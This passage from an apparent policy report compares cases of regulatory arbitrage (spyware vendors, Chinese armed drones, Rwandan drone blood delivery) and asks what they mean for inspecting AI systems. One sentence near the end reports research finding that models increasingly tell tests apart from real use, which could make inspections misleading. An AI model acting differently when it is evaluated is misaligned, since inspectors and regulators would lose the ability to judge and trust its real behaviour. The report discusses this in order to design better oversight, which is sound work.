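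It is harder to show that these arrangements caused additional abuse. In Greece, Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who investigated banks, discovered that Predator had infected his phone. But researchers also found Pegasus, the best-known product of NSO Group, on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries. NSO, an Israeli company, sold Pegasus with its government's permission, so a vendor with a single, powerful regulator also did great harm. To isolate the effect of lax jurisdictions, researchers would need a list of sales that one country refused and another allowed, and governments keep those records secret.

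Pressure from a large market had some effect. In November 2021, the United States restricted NSO's access to American technology, and within weeks Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37. Intellexa was more resilient. The United States imposed financial sanctions on Dilian and several of the group's companies in March 2024, but by September researchers at the security firm Recorded Future had found Predator's servers operating again.

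### Armed drones from China

For years, the United States sold armed drones only to its closest allies. It had agreed with other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987, to deny exports of large, long-range drones by default. After failing to get American armed drones, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought them from China, which had never joined the arrangement.

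Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of them from China. These numbers support the common complaint that countries that restrict exports lose sales to rivals. Officials in the first Trump administration used that complaint to justify loosening American drone export rules in 2018 and 2020.

The figure of 11 overestimates how many buyers American restraint sent to China. Chinese models cost a fraction of what an American Reaper does, so some of these governments would have bought them whatever Washington allowed. Restraint also delayed or weakened some buyers, even though it did not stop them, because the Chinese drones were not always good substitutes. American auditors reported in 2019 that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones was fully ready to fly, and Jordan put its own CH-4s up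 for sale the same year.

Some of the drones killed people outside any battle. In January 2020, a strike on a military academy in Tripoli killed 26 unarmed cadets. The BBC concluded that a Chinese Wing Loong II drone fired the missile and that the United Arab Emirates was operating such drones in Libya at the time. American drones might have been used in the same way if Washington had sold them. The United States could have attached conditions to the sale and withheld spare parts after such a strike, but it has often kept supplying allies whose air strikes killed civilians.

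### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

In October 2016, the Californian company Zipline began delivering blood by drone to hospitals in Rwanda. American rules generally required a pilot to keep a drone in sight, which would have made a national delivery service impossible. Rwanda's authorities agreed to longer flights. The country also has many hills and slow roads, so Zipline probably had good reasons to start there even if the two countries' rules had been the same.

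The main study of the service, published by Nisingizwe and colleagues in The Lancet Global Health in 2022, covered 12,733 blood orders between March 2017 and December 2019. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a review of research from sub-Saharan Africa, reports its results. An order took 49.6 minutes on average, including packing. Excluding preparation, drones were 79 or 98 minutes faster than road delivery, depending on how the researchers estimated driving times.

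The benefit of delivering blood by drone depended heavily on where the hospital was. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports that the time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes at different facilities. Saving three and a half hours can decide whether a woman bleeding after childbirth lives, while saving three minutes will rarely matter. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* also reports a 67 percent fall in the rate at which blood expired before use, presumably because a hospital that can get blood within the hour does not need to store as much.

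The Lancet study measured speed and waste but did not count crashes or near misses, and it compared the drones with estimated road journeys rather than with trucks carrying the same orders. Analyses done with the Rwandan health ministry link the service to a 51 percent drop in hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth, but *Mapping the research landscape* treats that figure as unconfirmed. By 2026, Zipline had made more than two million deliveries in six countries, so a serious and frequent danger to people on the ground would be hard to hide.

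Rwanda's drone deliveries of blood went well partly because the same government allowed the flights, paid for them and was responsible for the hospitals. It would have had to answer to the victims if a drone had crashed into a market, and it would have known if blood had arrived late. Arizona gained prestige from Uber's tests but knew little about them. The Mexican towns near the recycling plants had no say in the decision that sent them more batteries.

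### The cases side by side

| Case | Did activity move because of the rules? | Did more harm follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes. Makers usually launched in Europe first. | Probably. Europe-first devices had more alerts and recalls, but makers chose which devices to launch there. |
| Battery recycling | Yes. Exports to Mexico rose soon after the US limit changed. | Yes, near Mexican plants. The total for both countries is unknown. |
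| Banking | Probably. Banks with tight limits on their activities at home lent more freely abroad. | Unknown. Riskier firms got loans, but nobody measured the losses. |
| Shipping | Yes, though taxes and wages also mattered. | It depends on the flag, and port inspections reduced the danger. |
| Spyware | Probably, at least for some vendors. | Abuses followed, but a vendor licensed by one strong state caused them too. |
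| Armed drones | Partly. Price also drew buyers to China. | Civilians and cadets died, but American drones might have killed them as well. |
| Blood delivery | Partly. Rwanda also had a greater need. | The study did not measure accidents. It found faster deliveries and less waste. |

The table gives stronger support to the claim that rules move activity than to the claim that the move makes the world less safe, partly because harm is harder to measure. Customs officers count batteries as they cross a border, but a baby's low birthweight has many possible causes, and it is hard to tell which one was responsible. Near the Mexican plants, where researchers were able to measure harm well, they found it.

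These seven cases cannot show how often lax jurisdictions lead to unsafe deployment. Tanaka and colleagues chose battery recycling because the rule changed suddenly and good data existed, and they warn that the industry may not be typical. Spyware and sanctioned tankers are well known because something went wrong, while researchers rarely study companies that considered moving but stayed.

### How far the cases apply to AI

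Most AI is easier to move between jurisdictions than a car battery, and a developer, unlike a bank, does not need a branch in the town it serves. But a sepsis detector is tied to the hospital that uses it, which gives the hospital's government some power over it, just as a port's government has some power over the ships that dock there.

Companies can also take advantage of laxer jurisdictions without moving, by selling there first, as the stent makers did. A company that expects a two-year review in one country may first launch its diagnostic software in another, where patients get its benefits and are exposed to its mistakes sooner. Counting company relocations would therefore miss much of the effect. Records of where each product launched first, and on what evidence, would be more useful.

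Economists used birthweights that the Mexican health ministry had recorded for its own purposes to find damage that no air monitor had picked up. Even so, they didn't publish the evidence until 2022, although the change began in 2009. Harm from AI in hospitals will be as hard to find unless somebody records which patients a system assessed, what it advised and how they fared. European doctors used thousands of stents without learning which were best, because nobody kept such records. Ordinary use is therefore a poor substitute for trials unless a regulator sets up the records first.

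*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized and found that those with no public information about clinical studies had a higher risk of recall. This is an association, and devices without published studies may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a lenient reviewer of AI may run into the same problem as Europe's notified bodies. The study also found that recalls more often involved how people used the device than temperature or labeling. A country that copies another's approval may therefore miss faults that appear only when different staff use the product.

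AI models are harder to inspect than ships. An inspector can see a cracked hull, and the ship will be the same at its next port. To judge a model, an inspector needs test cases, access to the system and often the developer's help, and the developer may update the model a week later. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a careful inspection could be misleading in a way that a hull inspection is not.

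However, some parts of AI safety are as easy to check as a ship's lifeboats. An inspector can find out whether a hospital keeps logs, whether a nurse can overrule the system, and whether the version in use is the one that passed the trial. These checks don't require access to the developer's code, and they cover the safeguards least likely to spread through the market on their own.

Port inspections are the most encouraging precedent because they improved ship safety without requiring Liberia or Panama to change their laws. A government could similarly bar AI systems that fail its checks from hospitals, courts and roads, wherever the developer is based. Neighboring countries could share test results and incident reports, as port inspectors do, so that a developer could not take a product rejected in one country to another.

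This is harder for AI because no international convention defines, for example, a safe sepsis detector. Port inspectors mostly enforce conventions on safety and pollution that flag states had already accepted, so a Danish inspector and a Liberian registry at least agree on what a safe ship is. For AI, each government would have to write its own standard, and a group of governments would have to agree on one before sharing inspections could save much work. Europe's unfinished technical standards suggest how long that can take.

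Restricting market access also gives little protection against AI that people can use without anyone's permission. A criminal who downloads a model can avoid inspection, much as the owner of a sanctioned tanker does. Police forces and armies are a further problem because the government that would inspect the AI is also the customer. Greece investigated the Predator spyware after journalists and politicians complained, but a government that buys an unsafe targeting system for its own army does not have to pass another country's inspection. The spyware and drone cases are better guides to these uses than shipping. In both cases, the strictest supplier had some influence over buyers but could not stop them from going elsewhere.
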